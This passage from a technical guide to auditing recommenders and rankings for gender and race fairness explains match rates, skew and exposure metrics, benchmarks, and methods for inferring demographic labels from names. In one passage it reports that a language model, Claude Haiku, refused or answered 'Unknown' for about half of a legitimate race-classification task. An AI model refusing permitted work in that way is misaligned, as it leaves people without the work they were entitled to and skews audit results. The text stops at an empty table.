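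In practice, users do not all draw on the same pool. Suppose women ask more often for mentors in nursing and men for mentors in engineering, so that the pools for women's requests average 40% women. A match rate of 45% is then only five points above chance, and the other ten points of the apparent 15-point excess come from the fields women asked about. The baseline for each group should therefore be that group's average share of the pools from which its own lists were drawn.

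The match rate also varies widely from list to list. Ten mentors drawn at random from 30 women and 70 men will include five or more women about 14% of the time. A 50% match rate for one woman is therefore weak evidence that the system matches users by gender, and an auditor should average over many users before drawing that conclusion. These calculations assume that the labels are correct, since wrong labels can distort the match rate and the baseline.

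### Matching on gender and race together

The same calculation works for matches on both gender and race. Suppose the site's 100 mentors include four Black women, and two systems each recommend ten mentors to a Black woman.

| | Candidate pool | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Black men | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| White women | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| White men | 54 | 0 | 4 |
| Gender match | 30% | 50% | 50% |
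| Race match | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Joint match | 4% | 0% | 40% |

Systems A and B have the same excess when each attribute is judged separately: 20 points for gender and 30 for race. But the joint excess is −4 points for System A, which shows the user only Black men and white women, and 36 points for System B.

Averaging over both attributes also hides the difference. System A averages 0.5 because every mentor matches on one of the two attributes. System B also averages 0.5, with four full matches, two half matches and four complete mismatches. Taking the lowest score within each person before averaging over people solves this. A Black man recommended to a Black woman then scores 0 because his gender does not match, and the average over the list becomes the joint match rate. The egalitarian rule is too harsh across a whole list, but it is right within one person when the goal is to match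 on both attributes. Mitchell and colleagues get the same result by treating each combination of gender and race as its own attribute.

The baseline for a joint match should be calculated by counting the people in the pool who match on both gender and race. Multiplying the separate shares, 30% and 20%, would give 6%, but only 4% of these mentors are Black women. That is four people, so no system could show this user more than four joint matches. Chance variation is also a bigger problem with small groups. Ten names drawn at random from this pool would include no Black women about 65% of the time, so System A's list is not strong evidence of a fault unless the same thing keeps happening to many users who are Black women.

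### A user's identity and a user's past choices

A list can reflect a user's history without matching the user. If a woman has mostly read books by men, a system that learns from her reading will recommend more books by men. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a survey of the research, calls a list "calibrated" when its mix of groups reflects the user's past activity. If 80% of the books she has read are by men, a list in which 80% of the authors are men is perfectly calibrated, though her match rate is only 20%.

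The most detailed study of this question, *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2021), examined book authors. It found that common algorithms tend to pass on at least some of each reader's leaning toward male or female authors, though how strongly varies by algorithm. The study did not compare book authors' gender with the reader's own, so it measured calibration and group representation, not demographic match.

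The detailed figures come from Ekstrand and Kluver's 2019 preprint. They combined reading data from Amazon, BookCrossing (a reading community) and GoodReads (a social network for readers) with author records from libraries. From each site, they sampled 1,000 users who had rated at least five books by authors of known gender. They generated 50 recommendations per user with several collaborative filtering algorithms, which predict what a user will like from patterns in many users' behavior. The table shows the share of books written by women, among books whose author's gender is known, for algorithms that treated any interaction with a book as a sign of interest.

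| Source | Available books | Average reader's history | Average recommendations, by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30.6% | 39.4% | 36.5% to 40.1% |
| BookCrossing | 40.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% to 45.4% |
| GoodReads | 37.7% | 44.8% | 42.2% to 49.1% |

On average, the recommendations were closer to what people read than to equal numbers of women and men. But averages cannot show whether an algorithm matches its recommendations to each reader's history, because a system that gave everyone the same list with 40% women could produce the same average. Readers' histories varied widely, and some people read mostly women, though more read mostly men.

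To measure how far each algorithm followed the reader, Ekstrand and Kluver first estimated θ, the probability that a book the reader chooses is by a woman. Two women among five books is much weaker evidence than 20 among 50, so they used a Bayesian model that pulls estimates from short histories toward the average for all readers. They then fitted

logit(share of women recommended) = b + s × logit(θ) + random variation

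where the logit of a share x is log[x / (1 − x)]. If s is 1 and b is 0, the list reproduces the reader's own balance. If s is 0, the reader's balance has no effect. If s is 0.5 and b is 0, a reader whose books are 80% by women gets a list that is about 67% women, and one whose books are 20% by women gets about 33%. In both cases, the algorithm moves the list toward an even balance without ignoring the reader's taste.

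Most algorithms that learned from interactions had slopes above 0.5. Those that learned from star ratings responded less to the reader. Their values of b were negative, so someone who read women and men equally would be recommended more men.

Ekstrand and Kluver also tested how changing the balance by re-ranking, which means reordering a finished list to meet a further goal, affected accuracy. For the algorithms trained on interactions, their better method for getting equal numbers of women and men reduced accuracy by 2% to 8%. Matching each reader's own balance reduced accuracy by at most 4%, and in one case improved it slightly. The accuracy test somewhat favors this second goal because it measured whether the system could predict a book the user had already rated, and did not count good recommendations that the reader would never have found alone.

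The researchers could identify the author's gender for only about a third of GoodReads books and fewer than 30% of Amazon books, and they did not know whether the unidentified authors were more often women or men. The library file they used recorded only "male", "female" or "unknown". The missing labels could shift the overall shares considerably, but they would have to follow a more specific pattern to produce the slopes.

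### What studies with the user's gender add

Recommendations based on a user's past choices may indirectly match the user's demographic group, if people prefer their own group. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes a 2019 study by Thelwall, who found that GoodReads users were more likely to give high ratings to authors who shared their gender.

Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, used data on the gender of both users and artists. Users had declared their gender in two sets of listening records from the music site Last.fm, and artists' gender came from the music encyclopedia MusicBrainz. The researchers classified bands by the gender of most members and left out ties. About 82% of the artists they could classify were men. Women and men both listened mostly to male artists, but each group listened to artists of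 its own gender more than the other group did. The listening histories therefore contained some gender matching before any algorithm ran.

To see what the algorithms added, Shakespeare and colleagues calculated

bias disparity = (share in recommendations − share in history) / share in history

All four algorithms tested raised the share of men among the artists recommended to both women and men, and the one that recommended popular artists raised it most. This increases the match rate for male users and reduces it for female users. If the shift is the same size for both, the difference between what women and men see stays the same, so the algorithms have reduced women's group representation without matching users any more strongly. Bias disparity can also make equal shifts look unequal. If women's share falls from 25% to 20%, the bias disparity is −20% for women artists but about +7% for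 men, although both shares moved by five percentage points.

In a further experiment, Shakespeare and colleagues kept only listeners who strongly preferred women artists, and the pattern reversed, with the algorithms raising the share of women. This suggests that the algorithms exaggerate whichever preference dominates the data, rather than favoring men as such. However, the samples were small, with only 100 users in one dataset and 400 in the other.

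Listeners do not always favor artists of their own gender. *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, 2020) examined streaming by 200,000 US Spotify users. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, the study found no difference between women and men in the share of listening that went to women artists. A poster by the same researchers, *Gender representation in music streaming*, puts women artists' share of streams on Spotify at about one in five. When women and men give women artists the same share of their listening, an algorithm could follow every listener's history closely and still produce no excess match by gender. None of these studies of books and music measured matching by race.

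An auditor who has both the user's history and the user's gender can add a term to Ekstrand and Kluver's equation:

logit(share of women recommended) = b + s × logit(θ) + d × g + random variation

where g is 1 for women users and 0 for men. The coefficient d then estimates how much the lists of women and men differ when their histories have the same gender balance. A positive d would suggest that the system is matching on identity, or on something that goes with it, such as genre or occupation. A paired-profile test can separate these explanations better, because it holds the whole history constant and not just its gender balance.

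## Measuring group shares in a ranked list

Group representation, unlike the match rate, does not depend on who the user is. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) divides any measure of it into three steps: calculating the group's share, setting a target, and comparing the two. The most important choice is the target, or benchmark.

### Deviation and skew in the top k

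Suppose an employer searches for engineers, the candidate pool is 40% women, and the top 25 includes seven women, or 28%. The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

deviation at k = benchmark share − share of the top k

Women's deviation at 25 is 12 percentage points, and men's is −12. A positive value means the group has too few places, following the convention in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025).

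Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, use a ratio instead:

Skew@k = ln(share of the top k / benchmark share)

Women in this list have a skew of ln(0.28/0.40) = −0.36. Undoing the logarithm gives 0.70, so women hold 70% of the places they would have at the benchmark. Men have 72% of the places against a benchmark of 60%, for a skew of +0.18. Because of the logarithm, half the benchmark share and twice the benchmark share produce skews of the same size with opposite signs. Comparing audits requires checking the logarithm's base, since Geyik and colleagues define skew with the natural logarithm but print a base-10 value in their example. They give −0.3 for half the benchmark share, where the natural logarithm gives −0.69.

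When a group falls below its expected share, the same deviation produces a more negative skew if that expected share is small. A drop from 40% to 28% and a drop from 15% to 3% are both deviations of 12 points, but the first has a skew of −0.36 and the second a skew of −1.61. An auditor who reports both measures shows how many places the group has lost and what fraction of its expected share they represent.

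MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group, here −0.36, and MaxSkew@k is the highest. MinSkew can never be above zero, because the shares add up to 100% and so the groups can't all be overrepresented at once. As with joint matches, each combination of gender and race can count as a group. The auditor should name the group with the lowest skew, because MinSkew gives only the value.

### Exposure and the order of the list

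Deviation and skew count everyone in the top 25 equally, although users pay more attention to the first few names. An exposure measure gives each place a weight and adds up the weights of the places a group holds. A common choice for place j is

weight = 1 / log₂(j + 1)

which gives 1 to the first place, 0.5 to the third and about 0.21 to the 25th. A geometric model drops faster. In the version below, each place receives 90% of the attention of the place above it. The table shows how much exposure the same seven women would get in three different orders.

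| Places the women hold | Share of places | Share of exposure, logarithmic | Share of exposure, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| Every fourth place, from 1 to 25 | 28% | 32% | 30% |
| 19 to 25 | 28% | 19% | 8% |

All three lists have a skew of −0.36, but women's share of exposure is above the 40% benchmark in the first list and less than half the benchmark in the last.

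A tiny difference in scores can also produce a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018) introduced this family of measures in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, using an example of six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men first. With logarithmic weights, the women's average exposure is then 0.39 and the men's is 0.71. The women get 45% less exposure (the paper's text says 30%), though their average score is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims note that a score gap this small could come from 3% of employers being biased.

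The result depends on how user attention is modeled, and outside auditors can rarely observe that attention. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, tried different models on data from a resume search engine, a dating service and Google. They found that the same ranking could look biased for or against a group depending on the model. They also argue that logarithmic weights fall too slowly, since in a list of 100 the last eight results together get more weight than the first. They propose finding a pattern of attention that would make the list fair, then judging whether real users behave that way. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually prominent results draw more attention than their rank predicts.

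Extra exposure can also be a burden, as it was for the overloaded women mentors on the example site. *Signed Exposure* (2026) argues that in such cases an apparent gain in fairness may be a transfer of that burden.

### Short lists, absent groups and averages

In a list of three people, women can hold 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the places, so the list can't match a 40% target exactly. One woman comes closest, with a women's skew of ln(0.333/0.40) = −0.18. With two women, men's skew would be −0.59, so the best attainable MinSkew is −0.18. A panel of four, like LinkedIn's Premium Browsemaps, has the same limit, but its best list contains two women and the −0.18 is the men's skew.

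Behzad and colleagues therefore calculate the best attainable skew at each k and subtract it from the observed value. In the top 25, ten women would match the benchmark exactly, so the best attainable skew is zero and the example list keeps its skew of −0.36. Geyik and colleagues instead handle fractions by rounding the required number of women down. With a 40% benchmark, women must hold at least one of the first three places, two of the first five and ten of the first 25. They count the positions at which a list falls short. The list with women in places 19 to 25 falls short at 23 of its 25 positions.

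When a group is missing from the list, its skew is undefined because zero has no logarithm. The deviation can still be calculated, and is 40 points if the top 25 includes no women. Geyik and colleagues say the skew calculation may need an adjustment but don't specify one. Replacing the count of zero women with 0.5 gives a skew of −3.0, while replacing it with 0.1 gives −4.6. In an average over many searches, this arbitrary choice could outweigh everything else, so it is safer to report separately how many lists left the group out. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) documents both kinds of fault, unreachable ideal scores and division by zero, in measures of fairness to individual items.

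Skew is also noisy for small groups. If a group makes up 4% of a large pool, a proportional top 25 would include one member. One member gives a skew of zero and two give +0.69, while a random draw would include none 36% of the time. Errors in the benchmark also matter more for small groups. If the auditor estimates the group's share of the pool at 6% instead of 4%, a perfectly proportional list gets a skew of −0.41. MinSkew makes the noise worse, because with more small groups, at least one is more likely to have a very low value by chance.

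A single list gives a noisy measurement even for large groups, as it does for match rates. If 40% of a large pool are women, 25 names drawn at random will include seven or fewer women about 15% of the time. Averaging across lists reduces this noise, but the average skew of random lists is not zero. When Behzad and colleagues put real candidates in random order, women's average skew was −0.105 in the top 25 and −0.072 in the top 100, and men's was also negative. One reason is that a shortfall lowers the logarithm more than an equal surplus raises it. With a 40% benchmark, a share of 28% has a skew of −0.36, but a share of 52% has a skew of only +0.26. Auditors should therefore compare the skew of real lists with that of random orderings of the same candidates, as well as with zero.

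Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. If two searches both have a 40% benchmark and their top 25s include 5 and 15 women, their deviations are 20 and −20 points, which average zero. With the same benchmark, lists with 5 and 20 women have skews of −0.69 and +0.69, which also cancel out. MinSkew is never positive, so its values cannot cancel out, but its average mixes searches that disadvantage women with searches that disadvantage men.

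*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compares how search models rank the same profiles with feminine and masculine wording. In French, changing the wording moved profiles an average of 162 places under one model, but a measure of whether the moves favored one gender was close to neutral, at −0.03.

Whether errors should cancel depends on what the auditor is averaging. If the same five equally good candidates keep appearing in a job search, a system can rotate who comes first, and averaging each candidate's exposure shows whether they all got a fair turn. But extra exposure for women in searches for nurses does not make up for the places women engineers lose in searches for engineers. An auditor should average within each occupation before averaging across occupations, and publish the spread of results. *What's in a Query*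 (2025) goes further by comparing each group's whole distribution of accumulated attention with its distribution of relevance and reporting the largest gap.

### Choosing the benchmark

The example list has a skew of −0.36 because its benchmark, the retrieved pool, is 40% women. If the system had retrieved 28 women and 72 men, the same top 25 would have a skew of zero. If the benchmark were all qualified engineers, and half of them were women, the same list would have a skew of −0.58.

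Using a retrieved-pool benchmark isolates the effect of ranking but requires assuming that retrieval was fair. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches the search criteria as qualified and use that group's gender mix as the target. They connect this choice to equal opportunity, the principle that a qualified person's chance of reaching the top results should not depend on their group. The argument works only if the criteria identify qualified people equally well in every group. For example, a filter that requires ten years of unbroken employment would remove people who had taken time out to raise children, and those left would be counted as the whole qualified group.

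A pool benchmark also cannot detect people lost at retrieval, like the women whom the seniority filter removed on the mentoring site. An auditor with figures for the qualified workforce can separate the effect of retrieval from that of ranking, because skews add up:

ln(top k / workforce) = ln(top k / pool) + ln(pool / workforce)

If women make up 50% of the workforce, 40% of the pool and 28% of the top 25, the total skew is −0.58. Ranking accounts for −0.36 of this and retrieval for −0.22.

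The hiring dataset suggests that losses at retrieval are plausible. With one small model, the top 10 for the feminine and masculine versions of the profiles had nobody in common in French or German. With another model, profiles in French moved by an average of 525 places, mostly far below the point where a recruiter would stop reading. These shifts could still affect who enters the pool if a system retrieves only a few hundred people.

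A workforce benchmark can reveal exclusion at retrieval, but using one means assuming that official occupational categories match the search and that the current workforce is a suitable target. Sapiezynski and colleagues give the example of certified nurses in the United States, among whom women outnumber men by about 9.5 to one. Against that workforce, a list of nurses that is half women has a skew of −0.59 for women. If the workforce reflects past discrimination, a proportional list reproduces it. Reliable workforce figures may not exist for narrow searches, such as engineers in one city with a particular certificate.

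Using the general population as the benchmark assumes that a group's share of the list should match its share of society, regardless of its share of qualified people. That could suit a site that introduces schoolchildren to possible careers, but it suits a search for licensed surgeons less well, because a group could be underrepresented on the list as much because of medical schools as because of the recommender. Geyik and colleagues make a related point about demographic parity, which uses all candidates as the benchmark and doesn't account for qualifications.

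Equal shares assume that every group should be equally visible, whatever its size. They are close to the population benchmark for women and men, but can be far from it for race. With four racial groups, each would get 25% of the places, including a group that makes up 5% of the pool. Members of that group would appear five times as often as the average candidate. That could be intended on a page of role models, but it could overwhelm a small group of mentors.

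Another option is to give each group exposure in proportion to its relevance. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020), on a shared research task in scholarly search, uses this target. In Singh and Joachims's example, the women account for 49% of the total relevance but get only 36% of the exposure. The target takes merit into account, but it reproduces any bias in the relevance scores and is sensitive to their scale. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, added the same constant to every score in five searches. In two of them, this changed which group appeared to be at a disadvantage.

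Auditors can report results against more than one benchmark if they choose the benchmarks before looking at the results. In hiring, the candidate pool and the workforce are useful to include together because the difference between their group shares shows how much representation changed before ranking.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose the pool is still 40% women and the top 25 has 12 women, all in places 7 to 18. Women hold 48% of the places, so their skew is +0.18 and they appear overrepresented. With logarithmic weights, their share of exposure is 40%, the same as their share of the pool. But a random draw from this pool would leave women out of the first six places less than 5% of the time, so the list could fail a test for unfairness to women that checks every position. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, explains why the last two results differ. A list fails a position-by-position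 test if it falls short at any position, while exposure measures let later places compensate for earlier ones.

Such disagreements also occur on real data. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) applied a range of measures to four book recommenders and to systems from three scholarly search tasks. The measures often ranked the systems differently, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. They could not determine which design choices were responsible. A claim that one recommender is fairer than another may therefore hold only for the measure and dataset used to test it.

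For single lists, Raj and Ekstrand recommend attention-weighted rank fairness, which compares each group's share of exposure with a benchmark. It works with several groups and with uncertain labels, and the auditor can choose the attention model. They warn against ratios, which can become infinite when a group is absent. Schumacher and colleagues checked 11 measures against 13 desirable properties, and the version of attention-weighted rank fairness they tested had only one, that its scores stay within fixed limits. Its main fault was that it could not show which group got too little exposure, because its formula for the distance between the two sets of shares discards the direction. Subtracting a group's share of exposure from its benchmark keeps the direction, as the deviation at k does.

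The same problem affects NDKL, a measure that Geyik and colleagues propose alongside skew. NDKL takes a weighted average of the groups' skews at each position, then combines these averages into one number for the whole list, giving more weight to the top. When the benchmark is equal shares, the score is the same whether women or men are underrepresented. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) still uses NDKL as one of three fairness measures.

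Schumacher and colleagues also found that most scores change with the length of the list and the size of the groups, and that a list can score as nearly fair even when a very small minority is ranked at the bottom. If a group has two members in a list of 100 and both come last, its share of logarithmic exposure drops only from 2% to about 1.4%. Pairwise statistical parity, by contrast, gives this list the worst possible score, −1. It takes every pair of one person from each group, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the majority member ranks higher from the share in which the minority member does. However, a swap at the top of the list affects the score as much as a swap at the bottom, and the measure applies only when the system ranks everyone in the population.

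Two recent papers find similar disagreement among measures of how well a system serves its users, rather than whom it recommends. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026), two measures designed to account for similarity between users never picked the same model as the fairest. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) found that no existing measure of fairness between individuals could reliably replace measures of fairness between groups.

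Share and exposure measures that ignore relevance do not show whether a group's best-qualified members are near the top. If a system swaps the best-qualified woman in first place with the least-qualified woman in 25th, women's share, skew and exposure all stay the same. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* points out that a system could satisfy such a measure by choosing people at random within each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore reports exposure alongside a separate ranking error for each group, which counts how often the list puts a less skilled person above a more skilled one. The paper's test data included true skill scores, but in hiring or mentoring, an auditor would need independent assessments of the candidates to use this method.

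## Obtaining gender and race labels

Measuring match rates or group shares requires a demographic label for each person, which platforms often lack. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race. Label errors can compound when an auditor measures demographic match, because the measure compares two people's labels. If each label is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, both labels in a pair are right only 64% of the time.

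Self-reported labels record a person's identity, while labels based on names, photographs or annotators' judgments mostly indicate how others perceive that person. Pinney and colleagues found that research on search and recommendation uses the two kinds of label almost interchangeably. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that the choice should depend on what the audit is testing. A recruiter who sees only a résumé reacts to the gender that the name suggests, so an audit of résumé screening needs perceived gender. Perceived gender can change with the evidence, since people might take a woman named Alex for a man from her name but not from her appearance.

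Measuring demographic match may require both self-identified and perceived labels, because users know their own identity but see only the name and photograph of the person recommended. When an auditor wants to know identity, self-reports are the best source, followed by administrative records that contain them.

### Self-reports and administrative records

Self-reports are the most direct evidence of identity, and they can include non-binary and multiracial people if the form offers those answers. Their main weakness is that many people prefer not to give a company this information, and those who do may not be representative. In an analysis of LinkedIn members who had reported their race, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. Badrinarayanan and colleagues estimated the same shares at 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. The samples are not directly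 comparable, but the difference suggests that senior people may be more likely to answer.

LinkedIn tried adjusting for this self-selection statistically. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted results correctly showed the direction of the bias but did not reliably measure its size. The company would also have needed to recalibrate the adjustment for every system it tested.

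Some US states, including North Carolina and Florida, record self-reported race when people register to vote. North Carolina's file has 9.1 million records and is available online. These files have much better coverage than a voluntary survey, but they omit people who are not registered, and most states do not record race. An auditor also has to link each profile to the right voter, which is difficult when several people share a name. Linking intrudes on privacy more than a survey does, because it can also reveal a person's address, age and party registration, which voters did not provide for an audit of a recommender.

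Administrative records are less suitable for gender identity. The US Social Security Administration's baby name lists, which many name-based tools use, describe people at birth and have no non-binary category.

### Inferring gender and race from names

Almost every profile has a name, so inferring labels from names is cheap and covers most people. A typical tool looks up what share of the people with a given name in a reference dataset belong to each group. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) gives the example of Leslie. If 77% of the people named Leslie in the reference data are women, the tool gives a new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Labeling every Leslie a woman would be wrong for the other 23%. The reference population also matters, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States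 and a man's name in Italy.

Lockhart and colleagues compared the output of several tools with the self-reported identities of 19,924 people who had published social science articles. Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool, was wrong for only 4.6% of them, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. The error rate was 43% for Chinese women, 13% for Chinese men and 57% for transgender people. It was 100% for non-binary people because the tool has no non-binary label. The overall error rate was low partly because about two-thirds of the sample was white.

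Errors this uneven can distort estimates of group representation. Suppose a list has 50 Chinese women and 50 Chinese men, and every error labels a person as the other gender. The tool would label about 28 of the women and about seven of the men as women, so the list would appear to be 35% women.

Race errors also vary within groups. Black scholars with a parent who held a PhD were more likely to be labeled Black than those whose parents had not attended college, but the pattern was reversed for Indian scholars. An audit could therefore miss Black people from some family backgrounds more often than others.

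Some tools return no label for a name they do not recognize. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) found that the program gender-guesser confidently classified most European names but returned "unknown" for the majority of Chinese, Thai, Korean and Indonesian names. An audit that dropped people whose names came back "unknown" would mainly describe people with European names.

### Adding location with BISG

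Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race from a surname and a place of residence. Let r be a race, s a surname and g a place. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(r | s, g) = P(r, s, g) / P(s, g)

The numerator can be split into three factors:

P(r, s, g) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s)

The last factor is the probability that someone of race r with surname s lives in place g. The US Census tables that BISG uses give race by surname and race by place, but not all three together. BISG therefore assumes that surname says nothing more about where people live once their race is known:

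P(g | r, s) = P(g | r)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all races, so P(s) cancels, leaving

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every race r′. The table works through an example with three categories.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from surname | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Relative likelihood of living in this place | 3 | 1 | 2 |
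| Product | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total, 2.1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The second row means that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in this place. It does not show the place's racial makeup. If the country were 12% Black, 60% white and 28% other, the place would be 24% Black, 39% white and 37% other. Using the place's shares in the formula would count each group's national size twice, because the surname probabilities already reflect it. The result would be 38% Black and 50% white, wrongly changing the most likely race from Black to white.

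An extended version, BIFSG, also multiplies each product by P(f | r), the share of people of race r who have first name f. It assumes that first name, surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. If the person in the example has a first name twice as common among white people as in each of the other two categories, the probabilities become 0.60 Black, 0.32 white and 0.08 other.

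These independence assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that Asian Americans named Kim may be especially common in Los Angeles's Koreatown, and Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that relatives with the same surname may live near each other.

When LinkedIn compared versions of the method with its members' self-reports, adding first names did not meaningfully improve the results. Using first names and surnames without location scored slightly better overall but did worse for smaller racial groups, so the company kept the basic version. This test relied on the same self-selected 6% of members, so a different version could work best for everyone else.

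BISG also lacks data on rare surnames. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, explain that the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames that at least 100 people have, so the estimate for anyone with a rarer name depends on location alone. They propose replacing the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. Their method uses these lists to sort names into clusters, then compares the places where each cluster is common to the places where each group lives.

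For example, suppose one town is 80% group A and 20% group B, while another has the opposite mix. If a name cluster covers 5% of people in the first town and 2% in the second, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.05 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.02

where a and b are the shares of each group with a name in the cluster. The solution is 6% of group A and 1% of group B. This step matters because a list of typical names can mislead. The model's list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. In tests on US and Lebanese records, the method was about as accurate as BISG where BISG could be used, and it also worked for groups that BISG cannot cover.

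### Using probabilities in an audit

An auditor can measure group representation by adding up people's race probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race. The person in the table would count as 0.71 of a Black person, 0.19 of a white person and 0.10 of someone in another group. Chasalow and colleagues tested both approaches on Florida's voters. Assigning everyone their most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

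For demographic match, an auditor can multiply the probabilities for each pair and add the results:

expected match = Σ P(user is r) × P(recommended person is r)

If the user and the recommended person both have the probabilities in the table, the probability that their races match is about 0.56, even if two people in the "other" category count as a match. Labeling both as Black would record the match as certain. The formula assumes that the two people's races are unrelated once their names and locations are known, which may not hold if the recommender matches people by race. The next section covers statistical corrections for this kind of error.

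### Language models and the names they skip

Language models can infer race from a full name without a lookup table. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on samples of 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Given names and counties, Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of the Florida voters, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The improvement was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%. Both methods identified more than 86% of white voters.

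First names seem to explain much of the difference. Gemini's accuracy fell to 76.0% without them, but only to 82.8% without the county. GPT-4.1-mini did less well, identifying 48.9% of Florida's Black voters, nearly the same share as BISG. The models' training data may have included North Carolina's public voter file, but is less likely to have included Florida's, which the state releases only on request.

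In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) checked how many people each tool labels and how often those labels are right. The table shows results for 17,998 North Carolina voters who reported being white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Pyethnicity and Ethnicolr are programs trained on the spelling of names in voter files.

| Method | Voters labeled | Correct among those labeled | Correct among all voters |
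|---|---|---|---|
| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| BISG with census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| BISG with county | 99.5% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Ethnicolr | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Census surnames only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

Haiku appears to be the most accurate tool when its score excludes the voters it did not label, because it skipped difficult names. It refused to classify about 21% of voters and returned "Unknown" for another 29%. On the voters Haiku did label, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%. Haiku's "Unknown" answers were disproportionately for older Black voters, and excluding them could distort both group shares and match rates. Combining a language model's answers with BISG raised individual accuracy by 3.9 to 5.4 percentage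 points, and the combination with Gemini was the most accurate method in the study.

Gender inference showed a similar pattern in a test on 10,000 Chinese names written in the Roman alphabet. Haiku labeled only 8.2% of the names, and 85.1% of its labels matched the gender of most people with that name. Genderize.io labeled 79.3%, and 70.4% of its labels matched. The two were equally accurate on the 735 names that both labeled. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous names, and converting Chinese characters to Roman letters removes gender information that no model can recover from the spelling alone.

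Using a hosted language model also means sending people's names to another company, which may later change or retire the model and make the audit hard to repeat. Qwen avoids both problems because it can run on the auditor's own computer.

### Photographs and human annotators

Photographs show how a person looks to others, but some profiles lack them, and collecting them is more intrusive than using names already on display. They can still add information about race. Dasanaike cites a test on local elected officials in which a method combining photographs and names reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for BISG. On a random sample of 1,000 people from the same data, Gemini reached 90.4% from names and cities alone, so photographs may not be worth the loss of privacy.

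Automated gender classifiers for faces are less accurate for Black women, and Pinney and colleagues cite evidence that they perform worse for transgender people and cannot recognize non-binary people. The classifiers may also rely on irrelevant details. Dong and Wang describe research in which background colors helped predict gender even after the researchers removed the person from the image.

Human annotators can consider a name, a photograph and other profile details together, but they are slow and expensive, so auditors usually have them check only a sample. Their labels record perceived gender or race, which may depend on the annotator's background. Dong and Wang suggest asking recruiters to label names in a hiring audit, since recruiters' own perceptions could lead to discrimination.

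The LinkedIn audit by Behzad and colleagues used both names and annotation to label candidates. For gender, the researchers looked up about 26,000 candidates' first names in Social Security data and gave each name its more common gender. Two commercial tools filled in some of the missing labels, leaving 2.3% of candidates without one. Two of the researchers then labeled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photographs where available, and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time. This overall agreement supports using the labels to make broad comparisons between perceived women and men, but there could still be many errors for Chinese names.

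The race labels were much less reliable. Without candidates' locations, the researchers could not use BISG, so they applied Ethnicolr to first and last names. They checked the labels for 400 people.

| Race categories | Agreement between annotators | Average agreement with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
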